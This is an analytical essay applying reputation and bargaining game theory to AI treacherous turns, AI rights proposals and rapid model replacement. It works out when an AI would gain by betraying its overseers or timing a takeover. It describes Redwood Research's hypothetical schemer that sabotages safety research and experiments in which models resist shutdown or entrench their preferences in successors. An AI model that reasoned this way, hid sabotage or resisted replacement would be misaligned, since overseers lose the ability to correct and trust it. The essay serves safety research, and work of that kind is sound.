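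Suppose the AI in the worked example can take a guaranteed, one-off prize that ends the game. For instance, it could divert all of the agency's computing power to a goal of its own for a day, after which officials would remove it for good. If it complies forever instead, it earns 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, a total of 2/(1 − δ). Taking the prize is better for the AI only if it is worth more than 20 at δ = 0.9, or more than 200 at δ = 0.99. The threshold was only 11 at δ = 0.9 when overseers responded with permanent restriction, because the AI could still earn 1 per period afterwards. In both cases, a more patient AI needs a larger prize to make betrayal worthwhile.

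Bostrom's AI has a different prize in view, which is lasting control. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and gives the AI *x* in every period from then on, while failure leads to permanent restriction and a payoff of 1 per period. On average, the attempt is worth *px* + (1 − *p*) per period, and complying is worth 2. The attempt therefore pays when

*px* + (1 − *p*) > 2.

The discount factor does not appear in this condition because greater patience increases the weight the AI gives to later periods of control and to the later periods of delegation it would be risking by the same proportion. If failure leads to permanent shutdown and a payoff of 0, the condition becomes *px* > 2.

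| Value of control per period (*x*) | Chance of success needed if failure means restriction | Chance needed if failure means shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% |
| 11 | 10% | 18% |
| 101 | 1% | 2% |

The first row applies to an AI for which control is worth no more than exploiting an overseer who always delegates, and this AI needs at least even odds of success. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI whose goals would benefit from almost unlimited resources. This makes *x* very large, so the AI would accept a small chance of success. Much of the disagreement about the treacherous turn is therefore about how much more an AI could achieve with control than under delegation.

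### Why a patient AI would wait

A betrayal may become more likely to succeed over time, as the AI becomes more capable or as overseers who trust it give it more access. An AI that could already gain from betrayal may then gain more by waiting.

The surplus is the amount by which *px* + (1 − *p*) exceeds 2. If the AI waits one period, it earns 2 as usual and can make a better attempt in the next. Waiting is worthwhile when δ times the next period's surplus exceeds the present surplus. The surplus must therefore grow by more than about 11% per period to keep an AI waiting at δ = 0.9, but by only about 1% at δ = 0.99.

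For example, suppose control is worth 11 per period, and the AI's chance of success starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point each period. At 10%, the AI just breaks even by acting. An AI with δ = 0.9 acts after nine periods, when its chance has reached 19%. At δ = 0.98 it waits 49 periods and acts at 59%. At δ = 0.99 it waits 90 periods, until it is certain to succeed. A more patient AI therefore behaves well for longer, but the overseers are more likely to lose control when it acts.

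Military planners face a similar choice with a double agent, because using him to deceive the enemy risks exposing him. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) models when to use such a resource and when to save it for a more important event. The model implies that better observation may increase the potential for surprise. This may be because observers who have closely watched a consistent pattern become more confident that it will continue.

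Waiting is also risky if the opportunity may disappear. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyses this trade-off for an attacker who knows of a weakness in a computer system and wants to use it when the stakes are high, but may lose the chance by waiting. Suppose that in each period there is a 5% chance that overseers unknowingly close off the AI's route to control for good but leave its ordinary freedom intact. The AI with δ = 0.99 then acts when its chance of success reaches 26%, so it will probably fail.

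These calculations assume that overseers keep delegating until the AI betrays them. If they could work out the date of the betrayal in advance, whoever was in office at the time would restrict the AI. A strategic AI therefore has to make its timing hard to predict, which is also why it randomises in the fourth period of the five-period game.

### When the game can end early

The standard reputation theorems assume that play continues whatever happens. Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies games in which each side's actions affect the chance that play ends permanently, after which the long-lived player gets nothing. He finds that in these games a reputation can be worthless even to an extremely patient player whose actions everyone can see.

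Even a very patient AI can be shut down before it earns its overseers' trust. Under the doubling argument, overseers who start with a 1% prior that the AI always complies may restrict a compliant AI six times before they trust it. Suppose each restriction carries a 50% chance that the agency shuts the AI down for good. The AI then has a 1-in-64 chance of surviving all six, and the payoff guaranteed to a very patient AI falls from nearly 2 to about 0.03.

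Luo identifies two conditions that together restore the commitment payoff when there is a single commitment type. First, even allowing for the risk that play ends, the long-lived player must value the future enough to prefer its best rule to an immediate gain. Second, short-lived players must base their choices only on their current belief about the long-lived player's type. Without the second condition, there can be equilibria in which later players would reward the long-lived player for revealing that it is strategic, even though revealing this will probably end the game before any reward arrives.

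Luo applies the result to a chain store that may lose its whole business after a rival enters. If sharing the market is almost certain to put the chain out of business, and rivals respond only to their belief about its type, the chain always fights entry and rivals stay out. If rivals can also respond to other details of the past, the chain earns almost nothing in some equilibria. Luo mentions repeated trust games as a future application, so his theorems do not settle the case of an AI and its overseers.

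Permanent shutdown makes a failed betrayal worse for the AI if human overseers use it only in response to exploitation, as the last column of the table shows. But if they might shut the AI down however well it behaves, it gains less from complying. At δ = 0.99, a 10% chance of shutdown after every period lowers the one-off prize needed to make betrayal worthwhile from 200 to about 18.

The effect is larger if taking control would also free the AI from the risk of shutdown. When control is worth 3 per period and a failed attempt means shutdown, the AI needs a 67% chance of success if compliance carries no risk of shutdown. With a 10% risk of shutdown in each period of compliance, it needs only about 35% at δ = 0.9 and 6% at δ = 0.99. In this case, patience makes betrayal more attractive, because the AI is choosing between a short expected period of compliance and a chance at a very long period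 of control.

An irreversible act by the AI ends the game in the opposite way from Luo's model, since the AI keeps its payoff and the overseers can no longer respond. The AI then has no further use for its reputation, so the prospect of losing it cannot deter an attempt that is sure to succeed. For less certain attempts, the deterrents are the risk of failure and the value of what the AI would give up.

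### How much good conduct reveals

Critics of Bostrom's argument have proposed testing an AI thoroughly in a simulated world before releasing it. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's answer to an argument that sceptical theists make about God and evil. They hold that suffering which seems pointless may still serve a purpose beyond human understanding, so nobody can infer that it is pointless. Bostrom similarly argues that people can't infer that an AI is safe because it seems safe, since it may be following a longer-term plan than they can detect.

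Danaher accepts many of Bostrom's concerns, but doubts that Bostrom would treat any amount of good behaviour as sufficient evidence of an AI's safety. He argues that this either reduces Bostrom's position to absurdity or gives people another reason to share Bostrom's alarm. He also argues that the debate needs clearer standards for judging what is possible or probable for a superintelligence.

Under Bayes' rule, early cooperation supports a more limited conclusion. Suppose overseers assign a 40% probability to an AI that always complies, 20% to one that complies until it can seize control, and 40% to a careless AI that has a 10% chance of exploiting them in each period. After 50 periods of unbroken compliance, they can almost rule out the careless AI. The probability that the AI always complies rises from 40% to 66%, and the probability that it is waiting to seize control rises from 20% to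 33%.

Overseers have therefore learned something useful from the record, but the first possibility is still exactly twice as likely as the second. Anyone who becomes more worried about a treacherous turn after 50 good periods has learned only that the AI is not careless. To tell the remaining possibilities apart, overseers need other evidence, such as how the AI behaves when it believes a betrayal could succeed, or how it reaches its decisions.

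Well-meaning agents can also have reason to protect their reputations. In *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001), an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants may still give false advice, because the truth would make her look biased and her later advice would carry less weight. If she cares enough about her future influence, her advice conveys no information in equilibrium. A well-meaning AI could likewise recommend tests it knew were unnecessary, because if it advised skipping them, it would look like an AI that exploits its overseers.

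Bad results are also ambiguous. Arghal and colleagues let their agent vary in both honesty and ability, so a poor result may come from an honest agent that is not very capable.

### The assumptions that carry the argument

Early cooperation prepares for betrayal only if the AI's chance of successfully taking control rises over time. If that chance stays constant, the AI should try at once when it is above the threshold and never when it is below. The chance might stay constant if overseers strengthened their defences as quickly as the AI gained abilities. Bostrom expects a sufficiently capable AI to outgrow any such defences, and his argument depends on this expectation as much as on the AI's hidden motives.

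A plan to wait also requires goals that last. If retraining may replace an AI's goals, the AI has a reason to act early, even at poor odds, because from the standpoint of its present goals this risk is much like the risk of shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares advise people to think of a weaker AI as a different person from the superintelligence it may become, and argue that the weaker AI's promises may therefore not bind the stronger one. The same distinction weakens the idea that the weaker AI would plan on the stronger one's behalf, unless the two share goals. Yudkowsky and Soares's own prediction does not require a plan, because an AI may cooperate without reservation while it is weak and then behave differently when its abilities or goals change.

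Finally, the AI must recognise the right moment to act. If control is worth 11 per period and failure means restriction, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10%. Suppose an opportunity might be a test, but would succeed 80% of the time if it were real. It is worth taking only if the AI thinks the chance that it is real is above one in eight. If control is worth 101, the threshold is one in eighty. An AI that overestimates its odds will probably act too soon and fail, which would give overseers evidence that a better-informed AI would have withheld. The risk of such a mistake grows with the number of copies in use, since each copy has to judge the moment for itself and one failure could alert the overseers of all the others.

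## The view that a long future keeps an AI cooperating

Some writers expect a patient AI to keep cooperating because it values the distant future and would lose the benefits of later cooperation if it broke the peace. In Bostrom's account, by contrast, a patient AI behaves well while it waits for a chance to take control. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, have worked out the case for continued cooperation in most detail. They argue that people could make peace more valuable to AIs by giving them a few legal rights.

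### What a breach costs

In the worked example, suppose overseers always notice exploitation and respond with permanent restriction. A breach then raises the AI's payoff by 1 once and lowers it by 1 in every later period, a discounted loss of δ/(1 − δ). The AI therefore does at least as well by complying whenever δ is at least 1/2. The loss is 9 times the gain at δ = 0.9 and 99 times at δ = 0.99.

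More generally, if a breach raises the AI's payoff by *g* once and lowers it by *l* in each later period, the AI does at least as well by complying when δ ≥ *g*/(*g* + *l*). Overseers can therefore lower the threshold by reducing the gain from a breach or by making delegation more valuable to the AI. If delegation were worth 1 more to the AI whether it complied or exploited, the threshold would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

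The restriction does not have to be permanent. If overseers restrict the AI for two periods after a breach and then delegate again, its discounted loss is δ + δ², which is at least as large as the immediate gain of 1 when δ is about 0.62 or higher. One period of restriction is never enough, because the AI gives a loss tomorrow less weight than an equal gain today.

This example assumes that the worst overseers can do is restrict the AI, and that the AI can never escape their control. Salib and Goldstein drop both assumptions.

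### Why each side would strike first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers AIs that plan strategically, have goals that differ somewhat from people's, and are moderately powerful. They have some chance of escaping human control, but could also lose a conflict. Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. A developer would rather own a system whose goals match its own by 80% than by 40%, so it has reason to shut down or retrain the less aligned one. That AI has reason to resist, since either step would stop it from achieving its goals.

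Salib and Goldstein model humans as one player and AIs as another. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. AIs attack by permanently preventing humans from pursuing their own goals. Each side can instead ignore the other.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

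If humans ignore the AI, it earns 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it earns 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides attack and earn 1,000 each, although each would have earned 3,000 if neither had attacked. The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on their order, particularly on the assumption that striking is better than being struck.

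Threatening the AI with penalties would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down if they can. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would help much on its own. They consider an arrangement in which the AI works mostly for humans but is treated well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to a fight, and humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement could work, because giving the AI more than the 1,000 it gets from fighting would leave humans with less than 3,000. Humans would also gain by withdrawing the right later, and the AI could foresee this.

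### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, which corporations already have. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, since a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce smaller bargains, such as one in which an AI develops a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes.

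Without a court to enforce it, even a small bargain is a prisoner's dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's example, both sides earn 3 if they keep the bargain, but one side can earn 5 by taking what it was promised and giving nothing in return. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade and both earn 1. If the victim can sue, damages and legal costs reduce the cheat's payoff to 2, and both sides do better by keeping their word. Property rights stop the owner from confiscating what the AI earns, and the right to sue over harm keeps people from dictating terms by threatening to destroy it.

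Either side could still attack and earn 5,000, but attacking would end all trade. Each side earns 3 per trade, so after 1,667 trades it has earned more than an attack would have brought. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed.

This is true only of a very patient AI. Trade that never ends is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.9999, the number of trades required rises to 1,824. At δ = 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of trades is enough. How patient the AI must be over a year depends on how often the two sides trade. With one trade a day, it must value a payoff a year away at about 80% of the same payoff today. With one trade a month, it must value it at more than 99%. These percentages must also account for the risk that the AI won't be around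 to receive the later payoff.

The model also favours peace by assuming that a side that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it earned from trade beforehand. A real AI might keep those earnings, and would then compare the prize for attacking only with what it could still earn from trade. In the three-round version that Salib and Goldstein use as a proof of concept, three rounds of trade earn each side 12 in total, and attacking earns 10. If an AI could keep the 8 it had earned in two rounds and then attack, it would finish with 18 rather than 12. The argument therefore needs a future with no known end, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge elsewhere in the article.

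Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, the AI should attack if it expects humans to attack. Peace and war are both equilibria, in what game theorists call a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part. How sure the AI must be of human intentions depends on the value of trade. Suppose that humans decide at the start either to attack or to trade forever, and that the AI puts the chance of trade at *q*. If trade is worth *V*, keeping the peace is the better choice when

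*qV* ≥ 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*).

| Discount factor | Value of endless trade | Minimum chance that humans keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 0.9997 | 10,000 | 17% |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 4% |

A more patient AI would therefore accept a greater risk that humans will attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest reducing the AI's doubts by granting AIs the rights early, while humans could still easily control them without doing so. Because humans would be giving up something valuable, the grant would be a more convincing sign of their intentions than a promise.

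They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but the people in these studies needed one another's labour and had similar abilities, which may not be true of people and advanced AIs.

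### Why reputation might not replace law

People often keep agreements that would cost too much to enforce in court. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 episode of his podcast on AI safety research, Filan asked whether reputation could support trade with AIs without giving them new rights. Customers soon complain publicly about a company that cheats them, and an AI could likewise warn others about people who cheated it.

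Salib argued that reputation usually builds on a legal foundation, though he agreed that the ordinary economy relies heavily on reputation and did not claim that trade is impossible without law. Informal systems work best in small, close communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, whereas a complex economy requires commitments between strangers. More basically, the owner of an AI without rights can take everything in its account without breaking the law, because the money already legally belongs to the owner.

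The theory of short-lived players adds a reason that Salib did not give. A good reputation is valuable only to someone who will be around to use it. The AI may be around long enough, but an official who leaves next year has little to gain from a reputation for treating AIs fairly.

Salib and Goldstein avoid this difficulty by treating humanity as one lasting player. On their numbers, an official who counted only the 100 trades during her term would value peace at 300, far below the 5,000 from an attack. No single official would collect the full 5,000, but the developer's position is similar. Salib and Goldstein point out that the developer gets most of the benefit of shutting an AI down, while much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. The AI would have to rely on courts, or on trusts and similar arrangements that outlast the people who set them up.

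### Property without useful work

Guive Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 episode of the podcast, he told Filan that property rights could protect people even if AIs had no use for human labour. He presents this as the main way his proposal differs from Salib and Goldstein's. He argues that even if people lived entirely on income from land and shares, AIs would leave them alone because taking their property would make everyone else's less secure.

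Assadi's example is Alaska, where he puts the total value of property at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and divide that property among themselves. He thinks they refrain mainly because every other owner would wonder who was next, and people who fear losing their property have less reason to work and invest. He expects AIs to reason the same way if they earn wages and hold property. He would give these rights only to AIs with goals that persist from one situation to another, and did not think the models of early 2026 qualified.

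Filan objected that Alaskans are useful and resemble other Americans, while AIs could clearly distinguish those who produce something from those who do not. Assadi replied that today's useful AI will probably become obsolete one day too, and will then want to keep its savings. Even an AI that never expected to become obsolete might hold back, because weaker AIs that felt threatened could stop working for it or demand higher wages.

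This argument assumes that AIs see themselves as potential victims. They might instead see humans as a special case, much as people who respect one another's property take what they want from animals. Assadi answers that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, whereas AIs could always make people an offer they understood. He notes that Amazon doesn't seize the stock of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he may understand nothing about Amazon's internal systems.

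History offers both sides some support. Yudkowsky and Soares cite broken treaties with Native American tribes, and Assadi discusses the Cherokee, who had adopted American-style farming and government before the United States took their land. He considers the seizure a mistake even on selfish grounds, since it gave tribes further west good reason to fight instead of negotiating. But if he is right, sharing a system of property did not protect the weaker side from a government that misjudged its own interests.

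Assadi considers property rights only a partial solution. He put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5% to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that a single AI could do everything it needs by itself, and so would have no reason to care whether anyone else's property is safe.

### What could end the cooperation

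As an AI becomes more capable, an attack becomes more attractive to it. Salib and Goldstein illustrate why this need not lead to war. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting. Both would be better off with any peaceful division that gave each side more than 40%.

If the AI in this example were growing more powerful and its chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% of the total from a war, so humans could keep at most 28% in peace. Humans who foresaw this would do better to fight now, while they could still expect 40%, unless trade would increase the total by more than about 43% in the meantime. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this trap by creating new wealth, but it does so only if wealth grows fast enough to make up for humans' shrinking share. Salib told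 Filan that expected shifts in power do strengthen one side's reason to strike early.

An AI could also spend its earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that they would expect conflict anyway if AIs had no rights, so granting rights would at worst delay it. They concede that a delayed conflict could be worse, because humans might have had some chance of winning the earlier one. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. Humans could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would make victory less valuable to the AI.

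Salib and Goldstein argue that trade with people could remain valuable even if AIs become better than people at every task, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour should still pay an accountant $300 to do them, because her half hour is worth $500. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its machines, so that it could use its chips for something it valued more. But if electricity were the scarce resource, the AI would compete with people for something they need to live, and might prefer to take it all.

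Filan added that people could have a comparative advantage and still earn wages too low to live on, and that explaining a job to a person might take an AI more effort than doing it. Salib accepted both points. He thought it very important that neither side be able to see an obvious end to profitable trade.

If humans and AIs could foresee a date when trade would stop benefiting them, cooperation might collapse long before then, by the same backward reasoning as in the chain-store paradox. Each side would expect war on that date and would want to strike first. Salib thought the parties could ignore an end two million years away, but not one in the near future. Filan pointed out that research into how long human labour will stay valuable could therefore bring the conflict forward by finding the answer. Salib still concluded that it was probably better to know, because people could use the knowledge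 to change what happens.

Finally, the AIs might act together. Salib and Goldstein treat them as one player because copies with the same goals may coordinate perfectly. They warn that the incentives they describe could fail if AIs were free to multiply, and they oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves without oversight. Assadi's argument is more vulnerable to coordination because it needs AIs that differ in ability and worry about one another. If the AIs could agree to take human property and guarantee each other's, none of them would have to fear losing its own property next.

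Poor coordination among AIs is also a danger. Filan imagined many AIs, each with a 0.5% chance of seizing human property even though it would be unwise. If 200 such AIs act independently, the chance that at least one seizes property is 63%. The first seizure might weaken the others' reasons to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs with an interest in the property system might police one another.

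### Where the two views part

In Salib and Goldstein's model, a successful attack is worth a fixed 5,000, while the value of trade grows for as long as it lasts, so a sufficiently patient AI always does better by trading. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares expect victory to bring lasting control. The value of that control also grows with patience, so patience alone would not make trade the better choice.

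The cooperative view therefore needs a reason why an AI would achieve less by ruling people than by trading with them. One possible reason is comparative advantage, if people contribute more to the AI's goals than they use up. Assadi suggests that other AIs would respond to a seizure of power by withdrawing their work. A serious risk of defeat would also be a reason, but Bostrom expects that risk to fade as AIs improve.

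The views also differ on what the AI can expect from humans. An AI that would rather trade than rule may still attack if it believes its overseers will shut it down even if it cooperates. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is aimed at this AI, since enforceable rights could give it a reason not to attack. Rights would not stop an AI that was sure of winning and expected more from lasting control than from trade, because it would attack even if it trusted humans completely.

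## The view that current models are the short-lived side

An AI can benefit from patience only if it is still in service when the later rewards arrive. A developer may replace a model within months, while the developer itself and the state that oversees the model remain. The theory may then apply with the roles reversed, with the institution as the long-lived player and its models as the series of short-lived ones.

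Google DeepMind's releases in the autumn of 2026 show how fast models can follow one another. Gemini 4 Neon was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The first of the four, Gemini 4 Argon, became generally available on 13 October (Google's developer release notes, 2026). On 1 December, Google announced Argon's retirement (Releasebot, *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). From 15 December, all requests for Argon go to a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

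Argon will therefore have been in general service for nine weeks, less than Chris Fall's three months at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Other models stay available for much longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which predates the Gemini 3 series of November 2025, was still available in December 2026.

### The obsolescence argument

In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris considered what replacement would mean for an AI with hostile aims. They define a schemer as an AI that hides goals its developers would reject and acts strategically to further them. They call a schemer early if it has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, whether directly or through a successor it has shaped. Such an AI should expect more capable models to make it obsolete.

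They illustrate this with an imaginary model called CoCo-Q, which has automated software engineering at an AI company by March 2028. CoCo-Q would like to seize power but knows it would probably fail, so it mostly does what people ask. It occasionally sabotages safety research that could expose it, choosing work that people find hard to check. It never attempts a takeover. In December 2028, the company deploys a more capable model, CoCo-R, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover.

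Bostrom's AI behaves well while it waits to become stronger. CoCo-Q cannot expect to become stronger itself. The stronger AI will be a different model, possibly with different goals, so CoCo-Q may have as much to lose from it as people do. Redwood Research proposes paying early models to help against later ones, which would work only if the early models believed they would be paid.

### Patience multiplied by survival

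Suppose a developer keeps an AI in service from one period to the next with probability *s*, and the AI gets nothing after it is replaced. If the AI's discount factor is δ, it weights a payoff *t* periods away by δᵗ, and it has probability *s*ᵗ of still being in service to receive that payoff. It should therefore choose as if its discount factor were δ*s*.

With δ = 0.99 and a 90% chance of surviving each period, the effective discount factor is 0.891. The total value of complying forever falls from 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 to 2/(1 − 0.891), or about 18. The last column of the table gives the average payoff per period that a strategic AI can secure when overseers initially believe there is a 1% chance that it always complies.

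| Chance of surviving each period | Expected periods in service | Effective discount factor | Total value of complying | Secure average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No limit | 0.99 | 200 | 1.88 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.980 | 101 | 1.77 |
| 95% | 20 | 0.941 | 34 | 1.38 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.891 | 18 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.495 | 4 | 1.00 |

At a 90% chance of survival, reputation no longer guarantees the AI a gain. Overseers may restrict a compliant AI six times before they trust it, and those six periods now account for half of the total weight. The AI can do just as well by exploiting its overseers in every period. At 50%, the effective discount factor is below 1/2, so the AI would exploit an overseer even if every later one were certain to restrict it.

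Caring more about later rounds would make little difference. With a 90% chance of survival, even an AI that did not discount the future at all would value complying forever at only 20.

Like the risk of shutdown, the risk of replacement makes a quick gain more tempting, and the effect is largest if taking control would prevent replacement. If control is worth 11 per period and a failed attempt means shutdown, a 10% risk of replacement in each period lowers the chance of success the AI needs for an attempt to be worthwhile from 18% to 1.7% at δ = 0.99.

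If control is worth 101 per period, the required chance falls to about 0.2%, which is low enough to tempt some of the early schemers that Redwood Research describes. CoCo-Q therefore holds back only if its odds are very poor or its ambitions are fairly modest. Redwood Research thinks many early schemers could have modest ambitions. For example, an AI might want an easily provided form of well-being for itself, or care about a near-term cause such as animal welfare.

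The effect of replacement also depends on the length of a period. If each period is a week, a model with a 90% chance of surviving each one serves ten weeks on average, close to Argon's nine. But if each period is a single request from a new user, a model that answers thousands of requests a day is almost certain to survive to the next period. A model that gives any weight to later conversations can therefore be both long-lived relative to its users and short-lived relative to the company.

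These calculations assume that the AI never learns its retirement date. Google announced Argon's retirement date two weeks in advance. If both sides knew the date and overseers knew the AI was strategic, it would have no reason to comply during those two weeks, by the same backward reasoning as in the chain-store paradox. Before an announcement, the date can be hard to predict. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that another model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had still not appeared, although Google's chief executive had said it would arrive in June.

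### What counts as the player

Whether replacement ends the game for an AI depends on what "the AI" refers to. A model is a set of numerical weights, and each conversation is a separate process that uses them. The developer may also release successive models under one family name.

| Possible player | What it remembers | What could reward it | What it could want |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The current exchange and any notes in the prompt | Something it receives before the exchange ends | Success in the present task |
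| One set of weights | What it learned in training | Longer service or more freedom for its copies | That its copies keep running unchanged |
| A line of models | What developers or earlier models pass on | More freedom for later models | That later models pursue similar goals |

A single conversation is the closest of the three to a short-lived player. Redwood Research notes that an AI by default forgets a negotiation after it ends, while the people involved can keep what they learned. Those people could remind the AI by adding a summary to later prompts or by training it on documents about the agreement. Even then, one set of weights might not behave as a single player, because the AI may scheme in some contexts and seek immediate reward in others.

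An AI does not need to remember its past to have a reputation, because overseers keep the record of its behavior. A copy with no memory of earlier conversations can still have a reason to comply if it cares how overseers will treat later copies. But the reputation may pass to a different model. After 15 December, customers whose software requests the model Argon will get Carbon without changing anything, so Carbon may inherit trust based on Argon's behavior.

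*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) found that training can affect which of these players a model identifies with. Hao and Ho trained versions of five openly available models to describe themselves as their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training texts defined what "I" meant and when that "I" would end, but expressed no wish to continue. They then asked each version to choose between options in imagined situations.

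In one situation, a maintainer wants to shut down the model's current deployment, delete its weights there and give its work to a substitute. The versions that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time if the substitute was an identical copy and 18% of the time if it was an unrelated model. The versions that identified with their running process approved 11% of the time for a copy and 5% for an unrelated model. Without the extra training, the same models approved 47% of the time for a copy and 58% for an unrelated model, so they showed no preference for a copy.

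In terms of the calculation above, the training changed which events a model treated as the end of its game. A model that identifies with its weights has a high chance of survival as long as copies exist somewhere, even if each deployment is brief. But Hao and Ho measured only stated choices in hypothetical cases, and a model might act differently if it could really prevent its replacement.

### What an AI could want after its replacement

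An AI may also care about outcomes that it won't be around to see, just as an official may want to spare her successors trouble. If its goals are about the world rather than its own operation, it could be content for a later model to pursue them. It would then have a reason to build trust that its successors could use.

Concern for its successors can make the AI comply only if its own conduct affects how overseers treat them. Suppose that all later models will share its goals with probability *q*, and that overseers will trust those models if the present one complies but abandon the whole line if it betrays them. With δ = 0.99 and a 10% risk of replacement, complying is then worth about 18 + 182*q*, which is 109 if *q* is 50% and 37 if *q* is 10%. If overseers would treat the next model the same way whatever the present one did, the 182*q* term would not affect the AI's decision.

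A schemer could instead rely on its successors to seize power. According to Redwood Research, an early schemer keeps much influence over the future only if a later model takes over or prepares the way for another that does, and if the schemer's successors are willing to further its goals. Redwood Research describes three ways the second condition could hold and gives reasons to doubt each.

The simplest possibility is that later models happen to have similar goals, though this doesn't help an AI whose goals are about itself. If many different goals are compatible with good performance in training, two misaligned models may end up with different ones, and developers could make this more likely by changing the training data between models. Redwood Research adds that an AI may be unsure what it would value after reflection, and so unsure whether others would agree with it. A reader commenting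 on the essay objects that an AI could be unsure of its values and still expect other AIs to reach the same ones. Models that one developer releases weeks apart may also share much of their training, which would make similar goals more likely than if each model's goals were drawn at random.

A later model might also reward an earlier one for helping it to power. The two cannot agree on terms in advance, because the later model does not exist yet. Redwood Research compares the earlier model to someone who betrays a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will reward him, and notes that such traitors have had mixed success. Once the later model is in power, it may have no reason to reward the earlier one. People have an advantage as trading partners because they already exist and can negotiate openly.

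Finally, an AI that helps to train its successor could try to give it the same goals. Its own developers had failed to instill the goals they wanted while working openly, and the AI would have to work covertly and with less feedback. It might also not know its own values well enough to pass them on. Its chances of success would depend on whether it only scored the successor's answers or ran the entire training process.

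Hao and Ho tested whether models would choose to influence a successor in this way. Without the extra training, models left the successor under the operator's control in 96% of answers. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers, even though the operator had instructed them to develop it. In another scenario, a model was the last holder of its preferences and could permanently fix its successor's. Even models without the extra training passed on their own preferences in 98% of answers there. Current models may therefore be inclined to preserve their preferences, but these choices do not show that they could do so against a developer's wishes.

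### The company as the long-lived player

Reversing the roles does not produce trust in the original worked example. A short-lived AI earns 1 more by exploiting the overseer, whatever she does, so it exploits her however honourable her institution is. The company's reputation matters only when a model's best choice depends on what the company will do.

Suppose a company wants each model to report any flaws it has hidden in its work. In return, the company promises to fund a cause the model favours. Setting the money aside costs the company 1, and it gains 2 from a report. Each side chooses before seeing the other's choice. The model gains 1 by reporting if the money has been set aside and loses 1 if it has not, so it reports if it thinks the chance of payment is at least one half.

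Suppose the company's payoff is 1 if it provides no money and gets no report, 2 if it provides the promised money and the model reports, and 3 if it gets the report without providing the money. These are the same payoffs the AI has in the worked example. In a single round, the company does not provide the money and the model does not report.

The reputation theorems now apply to the company. Suppose models start with a 1% prior that the company always keeps its promises, and each model can see how the company treated earlier ones. Then at most six models will stay silent while the company keeps its promises. A company with a discount factor of δ = 0.99 from one model to the next can therefore secure a payoff of 1.88 instead of 1. Replacing models faster lets the company establish its reputation sooner, though it also weakens each model's reason to build trust. If a new model arrives every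 nine weeks, six models take about a year.

The company can gain without the models benefiting much. If the models think the company may be one that keeps its word only 51% of the time, the company, like a patient AI, can profit by keeping its word just that often. The models then gain almost nothing by reporting.

The guarantee also requires that models can see whether the company set money aside even when an earlier model stayed silent. If the company pays only after a report, and no model ever reports, later models can't learn whether it would have paid. Customers in the purchase game who never buy have the same problem. Redwood Research recommends making some deals with immediate payment, when an AI can show at once that its behaviour has improved. It thinks people are currently building a good record in their dealings with AIs.

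A model may have little reason to believe a company's record of keeping its promises, because the company chooses much of the model's training data and many of its instructions. If a company that broke its promises would have shown the model the same history, that history is no evidence of good faith. According to Redwood Research, developers could damage human credibility by trying to teach AIs invented facts.

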